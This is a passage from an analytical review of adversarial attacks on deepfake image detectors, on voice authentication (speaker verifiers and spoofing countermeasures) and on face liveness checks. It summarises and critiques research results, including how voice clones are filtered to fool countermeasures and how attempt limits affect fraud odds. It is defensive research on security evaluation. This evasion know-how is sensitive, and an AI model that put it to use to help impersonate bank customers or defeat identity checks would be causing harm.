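The frequency detector's performance fell the most because it relies almost entirely on the grid-like pattern that generators tend to leave in an image's frequency spectrum. It applies a simple classifier to that spectrum. Abdullah and colleagues averaged the spectra of 1,000 images of each type. The pattern was clear in the ordinary fakes but missing from the adversarial ones, whose spectrum resembled that of real photographs. None of the surrogates was designed to use frequencies, so the attack had not targeted the pattern. Any search that uses a capable image model to make a generator's output more like a photograph probably also tends to remove such patterns.

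UnivCLIP held up best. It uses features that CLIP learned from a huge variety of pictures rather than from one generator's flaws, so there may be no single trace that an attacker can remove to change the answer. But a pretrained model is not enough by itself. DE-FAKE also uses CLIP, and its catch rate fell by 76% to 80%, depending on the surrogate. With two of the three surrogates, it lost more than the frequency detector did. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that the caption is the weak point.

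UnivCLIP's losses also depended on the surrogate. They were below 5% when the surrogate was either of two smaller pretrained models, but 12.5% when it was another member of the CLIP family. Abdullah and colleagues then built a new detector on a model pretrained on 2 billion image–caption pairs, and it lost at most 0.41%. They could not use that model as the attacker's surrogate because of a software incompatibility, so these results could mean either that large pretrained models are hard to fool or that the attacker had the wrong surrogate.

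### The right surrogate

RAID, a collection of adversarial images, suggests that the wrong surrogate is the better explanation. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 photographs and used each of four text-to-image models to generate a synthetic counterpart from each photograph's caption. They perturbed all 24,000 images with three gradient-based methods, each at limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, which gave 216,000 adversarial images. The attacks targeted seven detectors at once. Three of these use CLIP, and one of the three has the same design as UnivCLIP.

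Before building the collection, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked the detectors one at a time with a limit of 16/255. Every detector's AUC fell to 5% or less in white-box attacks. They then tested each set of perturbed images on the other detectors, and the results depended largely on the type of model. The table gives the AUCs for the three CLIP-based detectors and for two older detectors that use convolutional networks, which build their answer from small patches of detail.

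| Perturbation built on | AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors | AUC of the other convolutional detectors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73–95% | 99% |
| A CLIP-based detector | 3–20% | 93–94% |
| A convolutional detector | 49–84% | 1–6% |

The detector with UnivCLIP's design kept an AUC of at least 82% when the surrogate did not use CLIP, but its AUC fell to 8% or 20% when the surrogate did. These results are only loosely comparable with Abdullah and colleagues', since RAID adds noise and does not change the content of a picture. Still, a detector of this kind seems to have little protection against an attacker who guesses which pretrained model it uses, and CLIP is an obvious guess.

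An attacker who cannot guess which type of detector is in use can perturb an image against several types at once. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this by attacking each of their seven detectors using the other six as surrogates, and the target's AUC fell to between 2% and 36%. This test favors the attacker, because the six often included a detector similar to the target. The least affected detector was the only one that judges an image in patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

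The finished collection gives a harder test, on nine detectors that were not used to make it. Eddoubi and colleagues trained four of them, and their AUCs fell from 82–89% to 65–75%. The other five came from research published in 2025 and 2026. Three of these had AUCs of 70% to 89%, which fell to between 56% and 67%. The other two fell much further, OmniAID from 78% to 15% and DDA from 93% to 34%. Recent detectors are therefore also vulnerable to transferred attacks, but the size of the drop varies widely.

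In one respect, RAID's figures overstate what a fraudster could do, because Eddoubi and colleagues also perturbed the genuine photographs to make them score as fake. A fraudster can't alter other people's genuine photographs, and the AUC should fall less if only the fakes change.

### A contest with two hidden detectors

The AADD-2025 contest tested whether attacks transfer to detectors that the attackers had never seen. Thirteen teams took part (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*). Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), whose team came third, describe the set-up in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*. The teams received two convolutional detectors and 1,403 fake images from generators such as Adobe Firefly, Flux and StyleGAN3. The organisers kept two more detectors hidden until the final evaluation: a vision transformer, which relates every part of a picture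 to every other part, and a convolutional network that worked on frequencies.

The score was

sum over 4 detectors and 1,403 images of SSIM(original, altered) × [1 if the detector answers "real", otherwise 0]

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures region by region. Identical pictures score 1.

The highest possible total was 4 × 1,403 = 5,612, and the winners scored 2,740. A team could have scored nearly 2,806 by fooling both known detectors with every image and altering the images almost imperceptibly, even if it never fooled a hidden detector. A team could therefore have won without any of its attacks transferring to the hidden detectors.

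The next two teams fooled the known detectors almost every time but rarely fooled the hidden ones. The runners-up, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), describe their attack in *MIG-COW*. They averaged the gradients of several surrogates and added a component at right angles to the average, so that weaknesses found in only one surrogate also shaped the perturbation. Their submitted images fooled each known detector 99.9% of the time, but fooled the hidden transformer only 1.5% of the time and the hidden frequency detector 9.7% of the time. Göller and colleagues fooled the known detectors 98% to 99% of the time and the hidden ones 3% to 4% of the time.

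Both teams expected one of the hidden detectors to be a transformer and used a transformer with the same architecture as a surrogate, but it did not help much. Seo and colleagues found after the contest that leaving their transformer out raised their average success on the hidden detectors from 5.6% to 7.2%, perhaps because the transformer was a poor stand-in, recognising only about 70% of the unaltered fakes. Göller and colleagues trained their own transformer but fooled the hidden one with only 45 of the 1,403 images. They point out that the organisers had trained the hidden detectors on an additional set of real faces. Using the same architecture is evidently not enough if the training differs. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tests adversarial training under similar limits on transfer.

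The winners changed the latent code of each image instead of its pixels (Pei, Ma et al., 2025, *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*). They encoded the fake with a diffusion model and ran one or two of the model's generation steps backwards. They then altered the resulting code and used the model to turn it back into an image. They raised the limit on changes until the surrogate detectors classified the image as real.

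Pei and colleagues compared the latent attack with a pixel attack by building adversarial images on one of the known convolutional detectors and testing them on the other. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the pixel attack fooled the second detector 15% of the time, at an average SSIM of 0.79. The latent attack fooled it every time, at an SSIM of 0.78. Doubling the pixel limit raised the pixel attack's success rate to 43% but reduced the SSIM to 0.60.

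A latent attack might transfer better because the decoder turns a small change in the code into a coordinated change of texture across part of the picture, which is less likely than pixel noise to depend on a quirk of one surrogate. Decoding may also overwrite some of the original generator's traces, although it adds traces of its own. The changes are also less conspicuous. Pei and colleagues found them mostly on the main subject, with the background almost untouched.

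But the advantage may be smaller than it looks in this comparison. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a pixel attack with two extra surrogates on the same pair of detectors and fooled them about 99% of the time. However, its images were more visibly altered (average SSIM 0.69), and it chose between two versions of each image by checking which one fooled the target, which an attacker with a single attempt could not do. In the contest, the latent attack finished only 31 points, or about 1%, ahead of a pixel attack.

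Battiato and colleagues conclude that latent attacks outperform pixel attacks and that the top two teams' methods transferred well, even to transformers. The claim about transfer is hard to reconcile with the runners-up's success rate of 1.5% on the hidden transformer. Pei and colleagues give no separate results for the hidden detectors, so the winning attack's success on them is unknown.

A later attack did much better on transformers. In *ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on fakes from the same contest, against five detectors that they had trained themselves. It fooled all three known detectors every time. It also fooled two unseen transformers with 44% and 41% of low-quality images, and with 32% and 29% of high-quality images. MS-GAGA, which had worked well between two convolutional networks, fooled one of these transformers with only 6% of the low-quality images.

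The ARMOR++ result is less impressive as evidence of transfer because all five detectors shared training images and started from models pretrained on the same dataset. Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of overlap help an attack transfer.

The image-quality figures are also odd. All the low-quality images fooled the known detectors, with an average SSIM of about 0.98, but the 44% that fooled the first transformer averaged 0.69. If these were the same versions of the images, the full set could average at most 0.86, even if the rest were unaltered. The transformer must therefore have been tested on different, more heavily altered versions, although Korgialas and colleagues describe a procedure that selects one final version of each image.

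### Visible damage and compression

Attacks that transfer between detectors usually reduce image quality. In RAID, the average SSIM was 0.85 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the perturbations imperceptible. At 8/255, attacking six detectors still lowered the seventh's AUC to between 5% and 45%, so the attack works without the most visible changes. Random noise within the same limits reduced the AUC by only 10% to 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so general damage to the picture does not explain the attack's success.

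Göller and colleagues made the trade-off deliberately. They barely altered the low-quality images, which kept an SSIM of 0.997, and five out of 710 fooled the hidden transformer. They allowed stronger changes to the high-quality images, which had an SSIM of 0.869, and 40 out of 693 fooled it. (They also used a different attack method for each group, so the extra strength may not explain the whole difference.)

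All of these studies measured quality automatically. Abdullah and colleagues found that their adversarial faces matched the requested descriptions as well as ordinary StyleCLIP edits did, with little measured loss of realism. These measures don't show whether a bank clerk or claims handler would notice anything wrong. But if a check is fully automated, nobody may look at the picture, so even obvious noise might not matter.

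Compression is a more serious problem for an attacker because many systems apply it to every upload. Eddoubi and colleagues saved images perturbed at 16/255 as JPEG files with a quality setting of 75. Before compression, the attack had reduced the AUC of the three CLIP-based detectors by 87% to 98%. Afterwards, the reduction was 45% to 67%. For the other four detectors, the reduction hardly changed, from 55–87% to 56–83%. Some of the remaining reduction may be due to compression itself, which Awad and colleagues found can make detectors miss fakes that nobody has attacked.

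RAID's perturbations were not designed to survive compression. An attacker who simulates compression while searching for a perturbation should lose less of its effect, though Eddoubi and colleagues expect such perturbations to transfer less well to unfamiliar detectors. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a perturbation that survives compression on upload and one that fools an unknown detector. AADD-2025 does not show how severe this trade-off is, because the organisers compressed the low-quality fakes before the teams altered them.

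### Fooling many frames at once

A video gives the detector more evidence, but how much this helps depends on how the system combines its frames. Suppose it averages the scores of 32 frames and flags the video if the average is 0.5 or more. If each frame of a fake scores 0.95 and a successful perturbation lowers that to 0.05, the attacker needs to fool only 17 frames:

(17 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.95) / 32 ≈ 0.47

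If the system flags a video whenever any single frame reaches the threshold, the attacker has to fool all 32 frames. If success on each frame were independent, an attack that works on 99% of frames would get 72% of videos through, and one that works on 95% would get 19% through. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together, and the attacker's chances would be better. The stricter rule would also flag more than a quarter of genuine videos if the false-alarm rate were 1% per frame, again assuming independence.

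Detectors that follow movement, lips or pulse through a whole clip should have an advantage over an attacker who can only work frame by frame. Perturbing each frame separately causes flicker, which could itself look like a sign of manipulation. Video compression is also likely to remove some of the perturbations, because it stores most frames as differences from their neighbours and discards faint detail. Neekhara and colleagues used the same perturbation for every frame, which avoids the flicker.

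Motion features offer much less protection in a white-box attack, because the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole clip. A clip of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values the attacker can adjust, compared with 150,528 in a single frame. This gives the attacker more room, since small changes to many values can add up to a large change in the detector's output.

The net result of these effects in practice is uncertain. RAID, AADD-2025, ARMOR++ and Abdullah and colleagues' study all used still images, so the best recent evidence on attacks is of little use for judging detectors that use motion.

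### Fakes that need no attack

Many detectors miss fakes even when nobody has altered them to evade detection. Eddoubi and colleagues first ran the published versions of four detectors on ordinary synthetic images and got AUCs of 91%, 68%, 46% and 45%, the last two slightly worse than guessing. They attacked the detectors only after retraining had raised the AUCs to between 84% and 99%. An operator who downloaded one of the published versions could therefore have had a much weaker detector than the ones attacked.

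Eddoubi and colleagues tested two commercial detection services on 50 synthetic images, before and after perturbation. One service caught 33 of the unaltered fakes and none of the perturbed ones. The other caught 30 of the unaltered fakes and 22 of the perturbed ones. The sample is small, but the results suggest that attacks can transfer to commercial systems, and that a fraudster would often have fooled these two services with unaltered images.

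New generators cause some of these failures. Abdullah and colleagues trained seven of their detectors on images from one version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, and tested them on images from 16 versions customised by internet users. More than 3,000 such versions were already available online. The customised versions changed brightness, sharpness, realism and similar qualities, but none was designed to evade detection. The share of fakes caught fell by an average of 20% for the most resilient detector and 54% for the least.

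The frequency detector, which had lost 88% of its catch rate in the adversarial test, was the most resilient to the customised generators. Their images still contained the spectral pattern it looks for, since the generators' makers had no reason to remove it. The strongest adversarial attack had reduced UnivCLIP's catch rate by 12.5%, but images from the eight versions customised with LoRA, a method that needs little computing power, reduced it by 43%. The two tests used different kinds of pictures, and in the adversarial one UnivCLIP had trained on images from the attacker's type of generator. Even so, a fraudster facing a detector like UnivCLIP might do better to download a generator the detector hasn't seen than to run an adversarial attack.

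## Can a cloned voice be altered to pass voice authentication?

To get through voice authentication, a cloned voice has to pass two checks, the speaker verifier and the spoofing countermeasure:

v(x) ≥ τᵥ and s(x) < τ

Here x is the recording, v(x) is its similarity to the customer's stored voice, s(x) is the countermeasure's "fake" score, and τᵥ and τ are the two thresholds. Many systems also use speech recognition to check that the caller has repeated a random phrase, which stops an attacker from replaying an old recording of the customer.

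A cloned voice often passes speaker verification without further alteration. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), tested 474 cloned recordings from a public dataset. Five speaker verifiers accepted between 60% and almost 100% of them, while 14 countermeasures accepted only 2% to 4%.

The attacker's main problem is therefore to lower the "fake" score without losing the voice match. This is hard because the two checks rely on some of the same properties of the sound. A person's voice is recognisable partly by its balance of frequencies, which also contains many traces of synthesis, so a filter strong enough to hide those traces may also make the voice sound like someone else's. Pushing a clone closer to the customer's voice can also add distortion that the countermeasure detects.

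### Removing the marks of machine speech

Most earlier attacks on countermeasures needed either the model's weights or hundreds of queries. Kassis and Hengartner also found that perturbations built on one countermeasure transferred poorly to others, so they looked for differences between human and machine speech that any countermeasure might use. In the synthetic speech of the time, the gaps between words were often too quiet, the breath and microphone noise at either end were missing, and there was no room echo. Many generators also left a faint characteristic noise.

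Kassis and Hengartner altered these features with ordinary sound processing and shifted some emphasis from low to middle frequencies. Finally, they used a surrogate verifier to move the voice closer to the customer's. The procedure took about four seconds per recording and did not query the target.

The countermeasures then accepted between 12% and 66% of the clones. For some countermeasures, changing only the silences produced much of the effect. AASIST, which Staněk and colleagues later found to rely mostly on the gaps in speech, accepted 2.3% of the unaltered clones, 13.3% after the changes to silence, and 24.9% after the whole procedure. The most resistant countermeasure was built on wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised model, which first learns general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. It accepted 1.9% of the unaltered clones and 11.6% after the whole procedure.

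The alterations modestly reduced acceptance by some speaker verifiers, from 86% to 75% at one and from 69% to 65% at Amazon's commercial one. Acceptance rose sharply at two verifiers of the same type as the surrogate. People noticed the alterations more. Twenty listeners compared clones with genuine recordings of the same person and judged the speakers to be different in 30% of comparisons for unaltered clones and 50% for altered ones. Altered clones were noticeably less convincing than the real customer, since listeners answered "different" for only 18% of pairs in which both recordings were genuine. Kassis and Hengartner call the 50% rate no better than a random guess, but listeners could also answer "not sure".

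### What six attempts are worth

The best-known result of this work is a success rate of 99% within six attempts. Kassis and Hengartner calculated that figure from the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Against the weaker systems, a single attempt succeeded about 54% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is then about 99% (1 − 0.46⁶). Across all 70 pairings of a verifier with a countermeasure, this six-attempt chance ranged from 10% to 99%. With the wav2vec countermeasure, it was between 16% and 43%.

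Amazon's service had no countermeasure during the original experiments, so Kassis and Hengartner paired it with academic ones. Amazon added its own after they reported their findings. The University of Waterloo's press release *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* gives separate figures for a "recent test" of the service, with 10% success in one four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. At 10% per attempt, the formula gives a 41% chance of success within five attempts (20 seconds) and 47% within six (24 seconds), so the 40% may be another calculated figure.

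Assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently is generous to the attacker. Kassis and Hengartner defend the assumption by pointing out that an attacker can choose from many cloning methods and recordings. But if the attacker uses the same cloning method each time, every attempt is likely to contain the same flaws, and some customers' voices may be harder to clone than others. The table shows three situations in which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average.

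| Attempts | Every attempt has a 10% chance | Half of customers have a 20% chance per attempt, half have none | One clone in ten always passes, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| 6 | 47% | 37% | 10% |

Lasting differences between customers lower the chance of success over several attempts. An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better than the formula predicts, though a rejection without further detail gives little to learn from.

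Locking an account after three failures limits the attempts on one customer, but a fraudster may not care whose account they get into. One attempt on each of 1,000 customers, with an average success rate of 10%, would give access to an expected 100 accounts, even if the outcomes are correlated. The fraudster would need recordings of all 1,000 people. Kassis and Hengartner assumed about 15 minutes of speech per victim for a good clone, while *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* assumes at least 10 seconds.

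### One filter for every sentence

An adversarial perturbation for a single recording is of little use when the bank chooses the phrase during the call. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, therefore trained a filter that an attacker can apply to any sentence. A filter replaces each value in the recording with a weighted sum of nearby values:

y[n] = Σₖ m[k] · x[n − k]

The filter's weights, m, act like equaliser settings and add a little reverberation. Panariello and colleagues adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise the total "fake" score over many clones from one speech generator, keeping the central weight at 1 to preserve most of the original sound. The resulting filter also works on new sentences and new speakers, as long as the same generator produced the clones. The filters had between 65 and 4,097 weights, whereas an ordinary perturbation could change any of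 the 64,000 values in a four-second recording.

Panariello and colleagues tested three countermeasures, two trained directly on waveforms and one built on self-supervised speech features. The table shows the highest equal error rate across filter lengths.

| Filter built on | AASIST | RawNet2 | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| AASIST | 13.9% | 23.9% | 3.6% |
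| RawNet2 | 2.4% | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-supervised | 0.2% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

The self-supervised countermeasure was vulnerable in the white-box test, but filters built on the other two countermeasures barely affected it. Filters built on the self-supervised countermeasure even made the clones easier for AASIST to detect.

Longer filters can hide more traces of cloning, but they also distort the voice until the verifier rejects it. Panariello and colleagues combined each countermeasure with a verifier and tested filters of 257 weights. The white-box filter raised the combined equal error rate from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST, but only from 1.5% to 1.6% with the self-supervised countermeasure. They attribute the smaller increase to the extra distortion needed to fool the self-supervised countermeasure, which weakens the match to the target speaker. Equal error rates are calculated with a threshold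 fitted to the test data, so a system with a fixed threshold could make more errors.

Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, aimed a filter at the speaker match instead. A verifier converts each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. Malacopula tries to minimise

1 − cos(f(y), f(e)), where y = Σₖ (xᵏ ∗ cₖ)

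Here f produces the embedding, e is a genuine recording of the customer, ∗ means filtering, and each cₖ is a separate set of filter weights. The powers xᵏ make the filter nonlinear. An ordinary filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already in the recording, but squaring a pure tone produces one at twice the frequency. Malacopula can therefore add frequencies the clone lacks. It needs a separate filter for each customer and speech generator.

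The filter made clones more successful against all three verifiers in the test, including one that was not used to build it. But it badly reduced sound quality, with typical scores on an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings falling from between 3 and 4 to between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected the filtered clones more easily than the unfiltered ones for 11 of 13 speech generators. Todisco and colleagues caution that the recordings were unusually clean and that the distortion resembles background noise, so it may be harder to recognise on a real call.

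### Later contests and detectors

ASVspoof 5 was the first edition of the contest to include adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues report that three of its seven adversarial attacks used Malafide, three used Malacopula and one used both. One voice converter was the least effective of all the attacks against the organisers' verifier, but adding Malacopula made it more effective. The organisers also trimmed the silence from the start and end of the evaluation recordings, so detectors could not rely on one of the cues that Kassis and Hengartner had exploited.

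Newer systems differ in how well they handle these attacks. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports that the vendor's detector recognises 15 of the 16 ASVspoof 5 attacks at least 99.9% of the time, including those with either filter. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single model that separates the right customer, the wrong speaker and fake speech. Six of the seven adversarial attacks were among the hardest for it. The vendor's result is good evidence that filters from 2024 don't transfer to its detector, but it doesn't show how the detector would do against a new filter built to fool it.

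Older and simpler detectors can fail without such careful attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares six detectors that work on raw waveforms with six that work on spectrograms, which show how a sound's frequencies change over time. The table gives the average AUC on five datasets.

| Change to the audio | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
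|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 86% |
| Shifted pitch | 57% | 50% |
| Filtering | 59% | 44% |
| Added noise | 52% | 48% |
| Fewer loudness levels | 60% | 43% |
| One gradient step | 35% | 35% |
| Projected gradient descent | 9% | 35% |

Spectrogram detectors did better on unaltered audio, but simple edits eliminated their advantage. However, one waveform detector's average AUC rose from 83% to 91% after filtering.

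The benchmark is a poor guide to fraud because it did not include a speaker verifier. Some pitch shifts were a full octave, and a clone altered that much would hardly pass as the customer. Some of the spectrogram results also cannot be right. An equal error rate of 21% means the AUC must be at least 0.79², or 62%, but the benchmark reports an AUC of 58% for one detector with that error rate. It is therefore unclear which kind of detector is more robust to attack.

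### Searching for a version that passes both checks

The spectral masking attack in *SMIA* changes only the quietest parts of a recording's spectrum, where people are unlikely to hear the difference. It uses the target's answers to search for a version that passes. With clones from a recent speech generator, it got past combinations of a verifier and a countermeasure between 66.5% and 100% of the time. With older clones from a public dataset, the range was 30% to 97%. (The paper's summary gives 82% for combined systems, but several of its own results are lower.)

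When the two checks were attacked separately, the verifier accepted 97.5% of the recordings and the countermeasure accepted 87.9%. If these outcomes were independent, about 86% of the recordings would pass both checks. Only 66.5% did, because the changes needed to fool this countermeasure also damaged the speaker match.

*SMIA* presents its attack as far stronger than Kassis and Hengartner's, based on an unfair comparison. Against one countermeasure, the new attack succeeded 95% of the time and the old one 12%. The old figure is for a single attempt, whereas the new attack could make up to 300 queries and needed about 22 on average to fool a countermeasure. At 12% per attempt, at least one of 22 independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time, so much of the apparent improvement could come from trying more often. A bank that allows three or six attempts would stop most searches of this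 length.

The search also works best when the target returns a score. If the target returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the search has almost nothing to guide it, because every failure counts as zero and the search stops at the first success.

An attacker can avoid queries altogether by training the speech generator to fool a detector. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) trained the vocoder, the part that produces the final waveform, with an extra penalty whenever a surrogate detector recognised its output as synthetic. The trained vocoder produced speech as quickly as before, and the speech needed no filter afterwards.

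Training against RawNet2 raised that detector's equal error rate from 5.8% to 39.1%. It also raised the rate of AASIST, which was not used in the training, from 0.9% to 21.1%. Training against two detectors at once raised AASIST's rate slightly further, to 23.3%, and RawNet2 then detected only 7% of the fakes.

This method also seems to avoid the usual loss of quality. Twenty expert listeners found the adversarial speech more realistic than the original vocoder's. Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors rely partly on flaws that people also dislike, so removing those flaws helps the speech evade detection and sound more realistic.

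These results may overstate how well the attack transfers. All three detectors were trained on the same recordings and on fakes from the same original vocoder, and shared training data tends to help transfer. They had not been trained on speech from the retrained vocoder, which may also explain some of their errors. Cui and colleagues did not test a speaker verifier, so it is unknown whether the improved speech would also better match a particular customer's voice.

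### Phone lines, codecs and loudspeakers

An ordinary phone line compresses speech and samples it 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz. Both steps can damage an attack, but they can also remove the evidence that a countermeasure needs to detect it.

Kassis and Hengartner sent their 474 altered clones through real phone calls. Only eight of the 14 countermeasures worked well enough on phone audio to be worth testing. The wav2vec countermeasure, which its developers had designed for such audio, accepted 6.0% of the altered clones, about half as many as without the phone line. The other seven accepted between 22% and 57%. Five of them accepted more than they had without the phone line, because the line weakened the detector more than it weakened the attack. All seven also accepted more unaltered clones, 8% to 14% over the phone line compared with 2% to 3% without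 it.

Better training can largely overcome this problem. The ASVspoof 5 recordings include 11 kinds of compression or transmission, some of them narrowband like a phone line, so the 99.9% detection rates in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* are not limited to clean audio. *SMIA* reports success rates of at least 99.5% after simulated internet calls, but only against speaker verifiers, so it provides little evidence about whether the attack would still fool a countermeasure after such a call.

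A perturbation is less likely to work when the sound is played through a loudspeaker, because the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone all change it. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured this with three loudspeakers and three phones. They perturbed recordings of real people, rather than clones, so that a verifier would mistake the speaker for someone else. These recordings contain no traces of synthesis for a countermeasure to find, although a human listener would still hear the original speaker.

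Every white-box attack succeeded without the loudspeaker. Playing the audio through it cut the success rate against the verifier RawNet3 to 33.5%, but the rate against another verifier, ECAPA, stayed at 100%. Wang, Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two process sound. ECAPA starts from standard features modelled on human hearing, while RawNet3 learns its own from the waveform, and these learned features may be more sensitive to distortion from playback.

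Perturbations built on three other verifiers survived better on RawNet3 than the white-box one did, succeeding 88.9% of the time as files and 79.5% through the loudspeaker. One likely reason is that the white-box search stopped as soon as the recording crossed the threshold, so even slight damage could push it back across. A perturbation that has to fool three models usually goes further past the threshold. However, all the verifiers had the same training data, which may also explain why these attacks transferred so much better than Kassis and Hengartner would have expected.

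An attacker can also allow for the distortion that loudspeakers and phones add to an altered voice. Wang, Lei and colleagues trained a network to imitate this distortion and used it in the search for effective alterations. The white-box success rate against RawNet3 doubled to 66.9%, and the success rate of the transferred attack on ECAPA rose from 57.8% to 75.8%, but that of the transferred attack on RawNet3 barely changed. These tests took place in a soundproof studio, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. An ordinary room would add noise and echo that the network had not learned to imitate, and a countermeasure designed to recognise replayed sound might detect that the voice came from a loudspeaker.

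## Can face liveness checks be fooled?

Face authentication, like voice authentication, usually involves two decisions. A face matcher compares the person at the camera with a stored photo, and a liveness check judges whether a real person is there. An impostor has to pass both, but their own face should pass only the liveness check, and a photo of the customer should pass only the matcher. Physical attacks try to combine the features that pass each check.

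### What a liveness check measures

Most fakes leave small visual traces. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu and Yu, 2026) lists moiré patterns, bright reflections, the texture of print and slight breaks in depth. Moiré appears when the pixel grid of a screen interferes with that of the camera's sensor. A screen or plastic mask reflects light in a broad, flat sheen that curved, matte skin does not produce. A photo is flat, so the nose is no closer to the camera than the ears. Some systems measure depth with a special sensor or add an infrared camera, while others estimate depth from an ordinary picture.

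A passive check analyses whatever the camera records. An active check prompts the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, or flashes colours on the phone's screen and checks for their reflection on the face. A printed photo can't blink, and an old recording is unlikely to contain the right head turn at the right moment. Prompts do little against a mask, though, because the wearer can move as asked.

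The visual traces of a fake are faint and vary with the camera, the lighting and the type of fake. Yu and Yu trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to describe the evidence in a picture before judging whether the face was real. The average of its two error rates, the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected, was 3.5% on the dataset it had trained on, but 27.3% and 40.9% on two unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50%. Before the last stage of training, the model also rejected some real people after describing glare or print marks that were not in the picture.

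More varied training data seems to help a lot. In *DINO-VPT*, Gallin-Martel, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, the one that had produced the 40.9% error. Its error was 9.1%, compared with 0.3% for the best rival they list. None of these tests involved adversarial examples, so an unfamiliar camera or room can be enough to make a weak liveness check fail.

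### Objects that have to fool two models

A pattern worn on the face has to survive printing, the lighting, the camera lens and changes in the angle of the head. The system then finds the face and aligns it to a standard position before comparing it (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*). A change of a few brightness levels would rarely survive all this, so attackers use strong patterns on something a person might plausibly wear. Researchers have tried glasses, hats and stickers, and *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes patterns on medical bandages.

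In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), researchers printed paper and fabric face masks with a pattern designed to prevent recognition, and had volunteers wear them while walking down a corridor past a camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that recognition accuracy for the 30 volunteers fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with the paper mask and 4.61% with the fabric one. But the researchers knew the face-matching model's weights, and their system had no liveness check. The wearers also only had to avoid being recognized, which is easier than impersonating a particular customer, as a fraudster at a bank must.

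A liveness check makes flat accessories much less useful. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, show that a flat patch stands out in depth and infrared images. They instead printed a three-dimensional piece, shaped and coloured like part of a face, for the attacker to wear. They designed it with a statistical model that describes any face as an average plus weighted variations:

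shape = average shape + B₁a + B₂b

colour = average colour + B₃c

The matrices B₁, B₂ and B₃ contain typical variations in identity, expression and skin texture. The search adjusts only the weights a, b and c, 224 numbers in all, so that a surrogate matcher rates the wearer's face as closer to the customer's. Adjusting thousands of surface points separately would give the search more freedom, but the result would be more likely to exploit a quirk of the surrogate. Restricting the search to these weights tends to keep the structure of a real face, and Yang and colleagues found that the resulting piece transferred better to unknown matchers.

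*Face De-Identification* reports 50 physical tests, compared with 3 to 30 in the earlier studies it lists. The printed pieces got past four commercial liveness services, two phones and two door-access systems. This is good evidence that one object can pass both face matching and a liveness check, but weak evidence about current products, which may have changed in the more than three years since. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that physical attacks often need special equipment, or a new search for each person, so they are better suited to attacking one valuable account than many ordinary ones.

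### Face morphs

A face morph is a single picture that resembles two people closely enough to match both. If an official accepts a morph as a passport photo, the applicant and an accomplice may both be able to travel on that passport. The simplest method aligns the eyes, nose and mouth of two photos and averages the pixels. Newer methods use image generators, which leave fewer visible signs of blending.

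Some morph detectors search a single picture for such signs. Others compare it with a trusted picture of the same person. In *Emergent Morphing Attack Detection in Open Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Ivanovska and Štruc, 2026), the researchers gave 19 openly available vision-language models a single face image and asked whether it was a morph. They calculated a score from the strength of the model's preference for "yes" over "no":

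P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z is the model's raw score for each word. None of the models had any special training for the task. The average equal error rate across all of them was 19.5%, but the best model had 2.75%, which beat detectors built for the purpose. That model made no errors on three older kinds of morph. On one recent kind, it had to reject 37.8% of genuine photos to catch 95% of the morphs. The 2.75% is probably a little flattering, since Ivanovska and Štruc picked the winner from 19 models using the same test pictures.

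### The Ghost Attack

A fraudster could also blend two faces in the air in front of the camera. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, did this with Pepper's Ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion. A sheet of glass lets through most of the light from the face behind it and reflects a little light from a bright picture off to the side. The camera receives a mixture:

captured image = (1 − R) × face behind the glass + R × reflected face

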